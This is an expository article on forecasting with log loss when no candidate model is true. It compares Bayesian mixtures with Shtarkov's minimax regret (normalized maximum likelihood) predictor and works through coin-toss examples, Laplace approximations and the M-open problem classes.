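# Bayesian mixtures and minimax regret predictors when no model is true

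## Predicting when none of the candidate models is true

Statistical forecasting usually starts from a collection of probability models. A hydrologist may have a dozen models of tomorrow's river level, and an economist may have a continuum of models that differ only in a growth rate. Often nobody believes that any of the models is more than a simplification, perhaps a crude one, but the forecaster still has to assign probabilities to future observations. Textbook theory instead assumes that one of the models generated the data and that more data will show which.

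Statisticians and information theorists have two main ways of turning such a collection of models into a single forecast. The Bayesian mixture averages the models' forecasts, shifting weight towards the models that have predicted well so far. The minimax regret predictor, which the information theorist Yuri Shtarkov derived in the late 1980s, minimizes the largest possible shortfall against the best model in hindsight. Comparing the two when no model is true requires a definition of good forecasting that does not assume one is.

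### The prediction game

*Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data* (Clarke and Chanda, 2025) describes prediction as a game between a forecaster and nature. In each round, every model acts as an *expert*, labeled θ, and supplies a probability density p(y | θ) for the next outcome y. The forecaster sees these densities and announces its own, q(y). Nature then produces y by any mechanism, random or not, and may take all of these densities into account. The forecaster incurs a loss of ln(1/q(y)). Experts may use earlier outcomes in later rounds, but the forecaster uses them only through the experts' densities.

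The forecaster's loss is the *log loss*, ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it gives a coin probability 0.6 of landing heads, the loss is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 for heads and ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 for tails, in units called nats because the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of the right outcome and infinite if it was certain of the wrong one. For continuous outcomes, p is a probability density, which can exceed 1 and make the loss negative.

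Clarke and Chanda warn that forecasts are sensitive to the choice of scoring rule. Log loss has a concrete meaning, though. With base 2, it is roughly the number of bits that a code designed around q needs to record the outcome, so achieving low log loss is nearly the same as compressing the data well.

Forecasters rarely have actual experts who announce densities. As Clarke and Chanda say, the experts are in practice a parametric family, such as all normal distributions with variance 1, and the forecaster may choose the family freely. Treating its members as experts is a way to make sense of the method without assuming that the family contains the true distribution. The forecaster does not have to agree with any one expert. If one expert always gives heads probability 0.5 and another always gives it 0.75, the forecaster can choose 0.6. Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture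 13*, notes that the forecaster's choice typically lies outside the family.

### One-step forecasts and whole sequences

Losses add up over rounds, and logarithms turn sums into products. Write yⁿ for the whole sequence y₁, …, yₙ. The chain rule of probability gives

q(yⁿ) = q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁) · … · q(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

so the cumulative loss over n rounds is just ln(1/q(yⁿ)). Take the forecaster who gives heads 0.6 every time and the outcomes head, head, tail, head. The four payments add up to 2.45 nats. The probability of the sequence under those forecasts is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0864, and ln(1/0.0864) is again 2.45.

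A distribution over full sequences also determines a sequential forecaster. Suppose a distribution over two tosses gives probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed order. Summing over the second toss gives a first forecast of 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 for heads. After a head, the forecast for another is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Koolen calls a sequential forecaster and a distribution over full sequences "two equivalent representations of the same object". The distribution leaves a forecast undefined only when the outcomes so far have probability zero, because the calculation would then divide by zero.

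Designing a forecaster for a fixed number of rounds n, called the *horizon*, therefore means choosing one density over sequences of length n. The density's conditional probabilities already specify how each forecast depends on past data, so the forecaster needs no separate rule for adapting.

### Regret, expected regret and KL divergence

Cumulative loss by itself says little about skill. Tosses of a fair coin cost ln 2 = 0.69 nats each under the best possible forecast. *Regret* corrects for this by subtracting the loss of the expert who did best on the same data:

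regret = ln(1/q(yⁿ)) − min over θ of ln(1/p(yⁿ | θ)).

If one expert always assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and another always assigns it 0.75, they give the sequence head, head, tail, head probabilities of 0.0625 and 0.1055, respectively. The second expert has the lower loss, 2.25 nats. A forecaster who always assigns heads a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 2.45 nats, and so a regret of 0.20. Regret can also be negative. Over three heads and two tails, the same forecaster has a lower loss than either expert and a regret of −0.10.

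Before the data arrive, nobody knows which sequence will occur. One response is to use the largest regret over all possible sequences. For the forecaster at 0.6 and four tosses, this is 0.89 nats, reached at both four heads and four tails. The alternative is to average the regret, which requires a random source P to average over.

The average version rests on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the expected extra log loss from forecasting with Q when the data come from P:

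D(P‖Q) = E_P [ ln( P(Y)/Q(Y) ) ].

If the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the divergence is 0.0216 nats per toss for the forecaster at 0.6, 0.0064 for the expert at 0.75 and 0.0823 for the expert at 0.5. *Expected regret* is the forecaster's expected cumulative loss minus that of the expert with the lowest expected loss. For n independent draws from P, *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (Feder and Polyanskiy, 2021) rewrites it as the forecaster's expected total divergence minus n times the smallest D(P‖P_θ) in the family, where P_θ is expert θ's distribution. Over four tosses, the expected regret is 4 × (0.0216 − 0.0064) = 0.061 nats. The loss from the coin's own randomness cancels because the forecaster and the expert both incur it.

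Expected regret differs from the average of regret. Expected regret compares the predictor with one expert, which the source determines before any toss. Regret compares it with whichever expert did best on the sequence, so its benchmark is at least as hard to match. For the 0.7 coin, regret averages 0.36 nats over four tosses, about six times the expected regret of 0.061.

### Closed, complete and open problems

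In 1994 the statisticians Bernardo and Smith sorted modelling problems into three classes by how the truth relates to the list of models. A problem is *M-closed* if a model on the list is true but the analyst does not know which. Only in this class can a prior weight on a model be the probability that it is true. A problem is *M-complete* if a true model exists but is out of reach. The analyst may then have a "belief model", the best available account of the data, which is too unwieldy for daily use but can be used to judge simpler models.

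The definition of *M-open* is disputed. In the common reading, which *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) adopts, the true model is not on the list and the analyst cannot write down its predictions for lack of time, expertise or computing power. A true model still exists on this reading, so the difference from M-complete is one of degree. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the definitions of the two classes "are not entirely agreed upon".

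Bertrand Clarke and several co-authors define M-open more strictly. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, reserve the term for data whose generator admits no true model that anyone can imagine. Their example is the collected works of Shakespeare as a string of letters. The string plainly had a generator, but they see no sense in modelling how he produced it. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, redraw the classes so that M-complete and M-open cannot overlap. In an M-open problem the analyst assumes no data generator, and "best predictor" has no meaning. They allow that some such data may be random, but randomness would not help if every outcome came from its own distribution, unrelated to the one before, because nothing would be stable enough to learn. Clarke and Chanda go furthest and assume that M-open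 data do not come from any stochastic process, so no consistent set of joint distributions lies behind them. In a consistent set, the distribution for ten outcomes implies the one for the first nine, and reordering the variables does not change the probabilities.

They write that the term M-open "is not precisely defined" and that two people may reasonably disagree about whether a data set is M-open or M-complete. They doubt that anyone can say what typical M-open data look like, since any clear pattern, even one of pure noise, would suggest a model. Data that look like draws from a normal distribution make an M-closed problem, and protein synthesis, with its many inputs and catalysts, is very likely M-complete. Their only "possible example" of an M-open problem is converting the world's great literature into a string of characters and trying to predict a new piece of great literature. They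 grant that predictions are possible, possibly even nontrivial ones, but think it likely that no model or optimal predictor could usefully predict the next great novel.

Even this example is contestable. Any program that gives probabilities for the next character defines, by the chain rule, a stochastic process over texts, and some such programs predict prose very well. We have no reason to call any of those processes the true source, but that is a weaker complaint than having no useful model. Clarke and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2013, when they suggested that an example by the statistician Merlise Clyde might be a very complex M-complete problem rather than an M-open one.

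The two recent definitions also differ on what separates M-complete from M-open. For Clarke and Yao, the distinction depends mainly on whether the analyst has formulated a belief model, so the same data can be M-complete for one analyst and M-open for another. For Clarke and Chanda, it depends on the data generator. Clarke and Yao's definition is easier to defend, because no one could tell from a finite record that its source was not a stochastic process. Any finite sequence could come from one, such as the process that gives that sequence probability one. "M-open" therefore makes better sense as a statement of what the forecaster is prepared to assume.

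### Two meanings of "no model is true"

The mathematics depends on whether the forecaster assumes a random source. If the source is the coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the family {0.5, 0.75} is *misspecified* because it doesn't contain the source, but probabilities and averages still exist, and expected regret is the natural measure. Theorems about what happens as n grows often assume such a source, even when their motivation is M-open. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* states that an asymptotic argument of its kind needs some conception of the data-generating process, so its working assumption is M-complete.

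Expected loss is undefined without an assumed source. Regret on the observed sequence and the largest regret over all sequences are still defined, so these are the measures that suit M-open problems in the strict sense.

Feder and Polyanskiy bring the cases under one expression,

min over q, max over P in Φ, max over θ of E_P [ ln( p(Yⁿ | θ)/q(Yⁿ) ) ],

where Φ is the set of sources that the forecaster wants to guard against. If Φ is the family itself, one expert is true. A larger Φ allows misspecification. If Φ contains every distribution over sequences, including those that put all their probability on a single sequence, the expression becomes the smallest achievable value of the largest regret. Enlarging Φ can only raise the value, since it gives the maximum more to choose from.

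So a limit on regret that holds for every sequence also limits expected regret under every random source. A forecaster who cannot decide whether a problem is M-complete or M-open can still rely on such a limit. The drawback is that the limit must also cover sequences that a particular source would almost never produce. The 0.7 coin gives four tails less than once in a hundred tries, but any guarantee for the forecaster at 0.6 that covers all sequences must allow for the 0.89 nats of regret at four tails.

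### Judging forecasts only against outcomes

If there is no true distribution, or none that anyone can write down, we cannot judge a forecast by how close it is to the truth. The *prequential principle* (from "prediction" and "sequential") provides a standard that does not require a true distribution. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state its weak form, that a criterion for assessing a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. The forecaster's method is irrelevant, and there may not have been a fixed one, as with a weather forecaster's daily chances of rain.

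The principle rules out some tests that look reasonable. Suppose a forecaster works from a joint distribution over a year's weather, and a critic compares the frequency of rain with the probabilities of rain that this distribution assigned to each day before any weather was known. Dawid and Vovk point out that two forecasters can issue identical forecasts day by day and still differ in those initial probabilities, because they would have reacted differently to weather that never came. The critic's test could then pass one forecaster and fail the other, even though their daily forecasts and the outcomes were the same. A strong form of the principle also requires that the statistical properties that justify a criterion hold, at least asymptotically, whatever joint distribution lies behind the forecasts and outcomes.

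Clarke and Chanda require that, in M-open prediction, the evaluation of a predictor be separate from its construction. They worry that an analyst who uses the same model to build a predictor and to evaluate it will learn little about how well it predicts real data.

Cumulative log loss satisfies the weak principle because it uses only the probabilities the forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. Regret also satisfies it if the experts' forecasts are part of the record. Expected regret and maximum regret do not, because both depend on forecasts that would have followed other outcomes. It is still reasonable to design a predictor around either of them, but a predictor with an excellent worst-case guarantee may lose to a cruder one on a particular stream of data, and only their losses on that stream can show whether it did.

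## The Bayesian mixture of experts

A forecaster can limit regret on every possible sequence by averaging the experts. Statisticians call this average a Bayesian mixture. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with the "mixture of experts" in neural networks, where a trained component routes each input to specialized subnetworks.

### From prior weights to forecasts

Suppose first that the family is countable, so that the forecaster can number the experts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before any data arrive, the forecaster gives each expert k a positive prior weight w_k, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture is the weighted average of the probabilities that the experts give to the whole sequence:

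m(yⁿ) = Σ w_k p_k(yⁿ).

Each expert's probabilities over sequences of length n sum to 1, so the mixture's do too, and the chain rule turns m into a forecast for every round. After t outcomes, the forecast for the next one is

m(yₜ₊₁ | yᵗ) = m(yᵗ⁺¹) / m(yᵗ) = Σ w_k p_k(yᵗ) p_k(yₜ₊₁ | yᵗ) / Σ w_k p_k(yᵗ).

This is again an average of the experts' forecasts, but expert k's weight is now proportional to w_k p_k(yᵗ). Since expert k's cumulative log loss so far is L_k = −ln p_k(yᵗ), the new weight is also proportional to

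w_k exp(−L_k).

If two experts start with equal weights and one loses a nat more than the other, that expert will have about 37% of the other's weight. The forecaster can update the weights without keeping the past data. In *Universality of Bayesian Predictions*, Sancetta (2012) does this after each round by multiplying each weight by the probability that the expert gave to the latest outcome, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. The forecaster also doesn't need to know in advance how many rounds there will be, because the mixture for n + 1 outcomes gives the first n outcomes the same probabilities as the mixture for n.

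The update is Bayes' rule with w_k in place of a prior probability, but the derivation does not require w_k to be the probability that expert k is true. For this reason, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) avoid the words "prior probabilities" in *Prediction, Learning and Games*, explaining that their setup "is not bayesian". They reach the same predictor from online learning, where a common method weights experts by exp(−ηL_k) and the constant η controls how quickly the forecaster reacts to losses. Under log loss, η = 1 gives Bayes' rule.

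Suppose one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.5, another always gives it 0.75, and their prior weights are equal. The mixture's first forecast for heads is then 0.625. If the outcomes are head, head, tail, head, the first head changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6 and raises the forecast to 0.65. The second head raises it to 0.673, and the tail lowers it to 0.632. The mixture's probabilities for the four outcomes multiply to 0.0840, the average of the two experts' own products, 0.0625 and 0.1055.

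Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe repeated horse races in which a gambler divides the whole fortune among the horses in proportion to a forecast. Suppose the gambler instead gives each expert k a share w_k of the starting money. In every race, each expert bets all its money according to its own forecasts, and no money moves between experts. Whatever the odds, their total after n races equals what a single gambler would have by betting the mixture's forecasts. Experts who predict well come to hold more of the money, so they have more influence on the combined bet.

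### A bound on regret for every sequence

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so m(yⁿ) ≥ w_k p_k(yⁿ) for every k. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

ln(1/m(yⁿ)) ≤ ln(1/p_k(yⁿ)) + ln(1/w_k).

The mixture's regret against expert k is therefore at most ln(1/w_k), for every sequence of any length. If N experts have equal weights, its regret against each of them is at most ln N. For a thousand experts, the bound is about 6.9 nats in total, however many outcomes the forecaster predicts.

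The proof uses only the weights, the experts' forecasts along the sequence that occurred, and the fact that the logarithm is increasing. It does not assume a true model, so the bound applies to M-open problems in the strictest sense.

Bayes' rule also shows when the bound is tight. Expert k's updated weight is w_k p_k(yⁿ)/m(yⁿ), so the regret against expert k is exactly

ln(updated weight of k / prior weight of k).

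The regret approaches ln(1/w_k) only as expert k's posterior weight approaches 1. In the four tosses above, the better expert's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.628, so the regret is ln(0.628/0.5) = 0.23 nats, well below the limit of ln 2 = 0.69.

Over all sequences of four tosses, this mixture's largest regret is 0.63 nats, at four tails, against 0.89 for the forecaster who always gives heads probability 0.6. The gap widens with the number of tosses. Over 100 tails, the fixed forecaster's regret is 22.3 nats, while the mixture's is still below 0.69. However, the mixture can never beat the best expert, because the probability it assigns to a sequence is an average of the experts' probabilities and so cannot exceed the largest of them. The fixed forecaster can beat the best expert on some sequences, which makes its regret negative there.

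For an infinite list of experts, the weights must shrink along the list. One choice that sums to 1 is w_k = 1/(k(k + 1)). On each sequence, the mixture's loss is at most the smallest value of L_k + ln(1/w_k) over the whole list. With these weights, the penalty ln(1/w_k) is 0.69 nats for the first expert and 13.8 for the thousandth. An expert far down the list therefore lowers this bound only if its loss L_k is small enough to offset its larger penalty.

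That smallest value is also the length of the two-part code, a cruder method of data compression. The two-part code first specifies an expert, which takes ln(1/w_k) nats, and then encodes the data using that expert's probabilities. Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, shows that the mixture with the same weights never needs a longer code and needs a shorter one whenever at least two experts give the data positive probability. The two-part code is longer in that case because it uses only one of the experts that could describe the data, while the mixture adds up the weighted probabilities from all of them.

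All of these guarantees are relative to the experts in the family. If every expert predicts badly, the mixture does too, and a small regret only means that it predicted almost as well as the best expert.

### Families with a continuous parameter

Most families in practice have a continuous parameter θ, and the mixture becomes an integral,

m(yⁿ) = ∫ p(yⁿ | θ) w(θ) dθ.

A single expert now has weight zero, so the bound ln(1/w_k) is infinite. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, constructs a very large family for which every mixture does have large regret, proportional to n, although another predictor does better. In smooth families with a few parameters, however, the experts close to the best one predict almost as well as it does, and together they have positive weight.

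Let A be the set of experts whose cumulative loss is within δ of the lowest, and let W(A) be their total prior weight. Restricting the integral to A gives regret of at most δ + ln(1/W(A)), again on every sequence. Sancetta proves the corresponding bound for expected loss when the source belongs to the family. As data accumulate, fewer experts stay within δ of the best. In a smooth family, their range typically shrinks like 1/√n in each of the d parameters, so W(A) shrinks like n^(−d/2) and the regret grows like (d/2) ln n.

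Laplace's method supplies the constant. It replaces the sharp peak of the likelihood p(yⁿ | θ) with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the label of the expert with the lowest loss on yⁿ. Near θ̂, a second-order expansion gives

ln p(yⁿ | θ) ≈ ln p(yⁿ | θ̂) − (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Î (θ − θ̂).

There is no first-order term because the slope is zero at a maximum inside the parameter range. The matrix Î is the *observed information*, −1/n times the second derivatives of ln p(yⁿ | θ) at θ̂. It measures how steeply the loss per outcome rises as one moves away from the best expert. The peak has a width of order 1/√n, so the weight density w(θ) is nearly constant across it, and w(θ̂) can come outside the integral. What remains is a Gaussian integral, equal to (2π/n)^(d/2) / √|Î|, where |Î| is the determinant. Therefore

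m(yⁿ) ≈ p(yⁿ | θ̂) · w(θ̂) · (2π/n)^(d/2) / √|Î|,

and the regret is approximately

(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln(√|Î| / w(θ̂)).

Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, give the approximation in this form. It resembles the countable bound, because the factor multiplying p(yⁿ | θ̂) is roughly the prior weight of the experts that the data cannot clearly separate from the best one, and the regret is the logarithm of its inverse. Ten times as much data adds (d/2) ln 10 to the regret, or 1.15 nats per parameter. The approximation does not depend on how the experts are labeled. If the forecaster describes coins by their odds of heads instead of their probability and converts the weight density to match, √|Î| and w(θ̂) change by the same factor.

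Many textbooks replace Î with the Fisher information, the average value the second derivatives would have if expert θ̂ had generated the data. In exponential families, such as the coin, normal and Poisson families, the two agree at θ̂ on every sequence. In other families they can differ. For example, the Cauchy family has bell-shaped densities with very heavy tails, and its Fisher information for the center θ is 1/2. But if every outcome is the same number, the observed information is 2, and using the Fisher information would understate the regret by ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats at any horizon. Grünwald points out that such constant gaps can persist when the family is not exponential and the data come from outside it. The formula with Î is safer when no expert is true, because it uses the curvature computed from the observed data.

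### When the approximation holds

*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (Miller, 2019) proves the Laplace approximation without assuming a true model or random data. The theorem concerns a sequence of functions, which here give each expert's average loss over the first n outcomes. The best expert θ̂ must converge to a point θ₀ as n grows, and the observed information must converge to a positive definite matrix, so the loss curves upward in every direction. Near θ̂, the error of the quadratic expansion must be at most a fixed multiple of the cubed distance from θ̂. Outside any fixed neighborhood of θ̂, every expert's average loss must exceed the lowest by a margin that does not shrink to zero. The weight density must be continuous and positive at θ₀.

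For the coin family with uniform weights, these requirements reduce to the fraction of heads tending to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The tosses need not be independent or random. An alternating sequence of heads and tails meets this requirement, although no expert in the family describes it well.

Convergence is still a substantial assumption in M-open problems, where the best expert may keep moving. For coins, the Laplace approximation holds even then, as long as the fraction of heads stays away from 0 and 1, because its error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the fraction. Other families need a separate argument. *Nonasymptotic Laplace approximation under model misspecification* (2020) gives upper and lower bounds on ln m(yⁿ) at finite n, with the Laplace value as the leading term, but the bounds require the updated weights to concentrate sufficiently.

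Positive weight near θ̂ matters most. Suppose a forecaster spreads all the weight over coins with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and 90 of the first 100 tosses are heads. The mixture cannot do better than its best coin, the one at 0.6, so its regret against the full coin family is at least 22.6 nats. If the pattern continued, the regret would keep growing in proportion to n. With any positive, continuous density over the whole range, the regret would grow only logarithmically.

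### One hundred coin tosses

The coin family is simple enough to check the approximation against exact values. Let θ be the probability of heads, anywhere from 0 to 1, with uniform weights w(θ) = 1. A sequence of n tosses with k heads has mixture probability

m(yⁿ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = 1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of sequences with k heads. The one-step forecast for heads after t tosses with k heads is (k + 1)/(t + 2). This is Laplace's rule, which amounts to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record and forecasting the resulting fraction.

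The best expert has θ̂ = k/n. Dividing its probability for the sequence by the mixture's gives an exact formula:

regret = ln(n + 1) + ln b,

where b is the probability that a coin with bias k/n gives exactly k heads in n tosses. Since b is a probability, its logarithm is at most zero, and the regret never exceeds ln(n + 1). *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (2026) uses the same observation to bound the regret of a related predictor on every data sequence.

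For n = 100, the exact and approximate regrets, in nats, are as follows.

| Heads in 100 tosses | Exact regret | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.084 | 2.077 |
| 10 | 2.589 | 2.588 |
| 1 | 3.620 | 3.691 |
| 0 | 4.615 | 1.384 |

On a balanced sequence the observed information is 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, so the approximate regret is ½ ln(100/2π) + ln 2 = 2.077 nats. This is 0.007 nats below the exact regret because the likelihood falls from its peak slightly faster than the bell curve does, which makes its integral slightly smaller and the regret slightly larger. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

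With no heads, the approximation fails. The likelihood is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, which is highest at θ = 0, the edge of the range. Its slope there is not zero, so the first-order term that Laplace's method drops is the most important one. The likelihood falls off over a distance of about 1/n instead of 1/√n, so fewer experts predict nearly as well as the best, and the regret is ln 101 = 4.62 nats. For such sequences the regret grows like ln n, twice as fast as for balanced ones. Putting the second derivative of the log-likelihood at θ = 0 into the formula gives Î = 1 and a regret of only 1.38 nats, while using the Fisher information 1/(θ̂(1 − θ̂)) gives an infinite regret.

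Laplace's rule gives the successive tails probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to 100/101. Their product is 1/101, so the mixture loses ln 101 ≈ 4.62 nats. The expert at θ = 0 gives every tail probability one and loses nothing. More than half of the mixture's loss comes in the first ten tosses, when it still gives heads a substantial probability. Weights that rise towards θ = 0 and θ = 1, such as the Jeffreys prior, reduce this loss.

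A finite grid of coins gives the same guarantee for 100 tosses. The fraction of heads is then always a multiple of 0.01, so the best coin in the continuum is always one of the 101 coins with θ = 0, 0.01, …, 1. A mixture that weights these coins equally has regret of at most ln 101 by the countable bound. But the forecaster must know the number of tosses in advance to choose this grid, whereas the uniform density works for any number of tosses.

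Forecasters can also mix mixtures. A forecaster who suspects that the coin is fair might give half the weight to the fair coin and half to the uniform mixture over all coins. On a balanced sequence of 100 tosses, the regret falls from 2.08 to 0.58 nats. On 100 tails, it rises from 4.62 to 5.31, an increase of ln 2. Sancetta applies the same argument to any finite collection of parametric families, showing that including a family with weight v adds at most ln(1/v) to the bound. A forecaster who is unsure how many parameters to use can therefore include several options without raising the bound much.

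### Aitchison's argument for the mixture

The bound ln(1/w_k) does not show that the mixture is better than other predictors. The usual argument that the mixture is better comes from a 1975 paper by the statistician John Aitchison. It assumes that one of the experts is true and that w(θ) is the probability that it is expert θ. If expert θ is true, a predictor Q has an expected extra loss of D(P_θ‖Q). The natural choice is the Q that minimizes the average of these divergences over θ, weighted by w(θ).

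To find it, write M for the mixture and split the logarithm ln(p_θ/q) into ln(p_θ/m) + ln(m/q). Averaging the second part over the outcomes and then over the experts is the same as averaging it over outcomes drawn from the mixture. This gives

∫ D(P_θ‖Q) w(θ) dθ = ∫ D(P_θ‖M) w(θ) dθ + D(M‖Q).

The first term on the right does not depend on Q. The second is never negative and is zero only if Q = M, so the mixture is the unique minimizer. Clarke and Yao give the argument for the next outcome, using the weights updated on the data so far, but it also applies to whole sequences.

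With the two coin experts at 0.5 and 0.75 and equal weights, the mixture M forecasts 0.625 for the first toss. The experts' average divergence from that forecast is 0.0338 nats, compared with 0.0351 nats for the forecaster Q at 0.6. The difference of 0.0013 nats is D(M‖Q).

Clarke and Yao state that the result holds if p_θ is the true density. When the source lies outside the family, the source's divergence from the forecast is the relevant quantity. Aitchison's average omits this divergence because it covers only sources in the family, all of which the forecaster knows to be false. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.55, the mixture's first forecast has a divergence of 0.0117 nats, more than double the 0.0051 of the forecaster who assigns 0.6.

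Clarke and Chanda rule out expectations in strict M-open problems, so D(P_θ‖Q) is not an expected loss that the forecaster faces there. Clarke and Yao treat the weights in these problems as a view of each expert's reliability before the data arrive. The identity still holds, and the mixture is still the density with the smallest weighted average divergence from the experts. This makes it a sensible compromise among their forecasts but does not show how well it will predict. The bound ln(1/w_k) also holds, because it does not rely on expectations, but it does not settle whether another predictor could guarantee a smaller regret.

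## The minimax regret predictor

The Bayesian mixture does not minimize the largest possible regret. For the two coin experts at 0.5 and 0.75 with equal weights, its largest regret over four tosses is 0.63 nats. The Shtarkov predictor, also called normalized maximum likelihood (NML), lowers this to 0.35 nats, and no other predictor does as well.

### Shtarkov's solution

Fix the horizon n. For each sequence yⁿ, let p̂(yⁿ) be the *maximized likelihood*, the highest probability that any expert gives to that sequence. A predictor q then has regret ln(p̂(yⁿ)/q(yⁿ)), and the problem is to find

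min over q, max over yⁿ of ln( p̂(yⁿ) / q(yⁿ) ).

Koolen starts from the round-by-round game, in which the forecaster and nature respond to each other's moves, and reduces it to this form. Nature gains nothing by adapting, because q contains a forecast for every possible history.

If the forecaster could use p̂ itself as the predictor, regret would be zero on every sequence. But p̂ takes its values from different experts, so they add up to more than 1 unless all the experts agree. Shtarkov's solution divides by the total:

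S = Σ p̂(yⁿ), q*(yⁿ) = p̂(yⁿ) / S,

where the sum runs over all sequences of length n and becomes an integral for continuous outcomes. The regret of q* is ln(p̂(yⁿ)/q*(yⁿ)) = ln S on every sequence.

No other predictor does as well as q*. The probabilities each predictor gives to the sequences add up to 1, so any q that differs from q* must give some sequence a lower probability than q* does, and its regret on that sequence exceeds ln S. This is the proof in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) proves that the maximum regret is at least ln S from the fact that the largest of several ratios is at least the sum of their numerators divided by the sum of their denominators. The ratios are p̂(yⁿ)/q(yⁿ), whose numerators add up to S and denominators to 1, so the largest is at least S.

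If sequences are drawn from q*, the regret of any predictor q averages ln S + D(q*‖q), so its largest regret exceeds ln S by at least D(q*‖q). Every forecaster therefore has an average regret of at least ln S when sequences are drawn from q*. No other distribution P can force a higher average, because a forecaster who knew P could forecast with P itself, and the regret would then average ln S − D(P‖q*).

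The regret guarantee of ln S holds on every sequence, so it doesn't require a true expert or a random source. The draws from q* appear only in the proof.

The sum S also measures how varied the family is. For N experts, S is at most N, because the largest of several probabilities is at most their sum. It equals N only if no sequence has positive probability under more than one expert. Koolen interprets S as the number of experts that are "essentially different" at the given horizon. For the two coin experts over four tosses, S is 1.43, and ln 1.43 gives the 0.35 nats above. For the family of all coins, S is 2 for one toss, 2.5 for two and about 13.2 for 100.

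### Two coin tosses

In a two-toss example, the experts are all coins with heads probability θ from 0 to 1. If both tosses are heads, the best expert is the coin that always lands heads, and the maximized likelihood is 1. Two tails also give 1. For one head and one tail in either order, the best expert is the fair coin, which gives the sequence probability 1/4. The Shtarkov predictor divides each of these four values by their sum, 2.5, so it gives probability 0.4 to two heads, 0.4 to two tails, and 0.1 to each mixed sequence. Its first forecast for heads is therefore 0.5, and after a head it forecasts another with probability 0.8.

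The uniform mixture gives the matching pairs probability 1/3 each and the mixed pairs 1/6 each. The mixture with the Jeffreys prior, whose density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), gives heads probability (k + ½)/(t + 1) after k heads in t tosses, so the matching pairs get 3/8 each and the mixed pairs 1/8 each. The probabilities, and the regrets in nats, are as follows.

| Predictor | Each matching pair | Regret | Each mixed pair | Regret |
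|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shtarkov | 0.400 | ln 2.5 = 0.916 | 0.100 | ln 2.5 = 0.916 |
| Jeffreys mixture | 0.375 | ln(8/3) = 0.981 | 0.125 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| Uniform mixture | 0.333 | ln 3 = 1.099 | 0.167 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 |

The Shtarkov predictor has the smallest worst-case regret but the highest regret on the mixed pairs. It lowers its loss on the hardest sequences by raising it on the easier ones, until every sequence has the same regret.

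The trade-off is larger at 100 tosses. The Shtarkov predictor's regret is 2.58 nats on every sequence, while the largest regrets of the Jeffreys and uniform mixtures are 2.88 and 4.62, both reached when all the tosses match. But the uniform mixture has lower regret than the Shtarkov predictor when the number of heads is from 11 to 89, as it is in almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. A forecaster who thinks that very few heads or very few tails are unlikely may reasonably prefer the uniform mixture, even though its largest regret is higher.

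### Why the horizon matters

Unlike the mixture, the Shtarkov predictor depends on the horizon. With three tosses, the maximized likelihood is 1 for three heads and for three tails, and 4/27 for each of the six other sequences. The sum is 26/9. The three-toss predictor therefore gives two heads at the start a probability of

(1 + 4/27) / (26/9) = 31/78 = 0.397,

and not 2/5. Since the two-toss solution is not the start of the three-toss solution, no single stochastic process contains both. Clarke and Chanda conjecture that Shtarkov solutions generally fail this consistency requirement, and three coin tosses are enough to confirm it for the coin family.

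The forecaster must know the horizon before the first round. After one head, the forecast probability of another head is 0.8 with a horizon of two, 0.795 with three and 0.791 with four. As the horizon grows, this probability approaches 0.75, which is the Jeffreys mixture's forecast at every horizon. Misjudging the horizon raises the largest regret only slightly here. A forecaster who plans for three tosses but stops after two has a largest regret of 0.923 nats instead of 0.916.

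Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues (2013), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families*, show that the Shtarkov predictor depends on the horizon in every one-dimensional exponential family where S is finite. They conjecture that the same is true of models in general, although the conjecture needs to exclude trivial cases such as a family with one expert.

The horizon also makes the predictor slow to compute. Each forecast requires adding up p̂ over every possible continuation of the data, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the number of rounds left. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (Barron, Roos and Watanabe, 2014) avoids the long sum by writing the Shtarkov predictor exactly as a weighted sum of experts. For two tosses, one solution gives weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the coins with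 heads probabilities 0, ½ and 1. Two heads then have probability 0.3 + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.4, which matches the Shtarkov predictor. For three tosses, equally spaced coins at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 need weights of 7/26, 6/26, 6/26 and 7/26. In these cases, the predictor for each horizon is a Bayesian mixture, but its prior weights change with the horizon.

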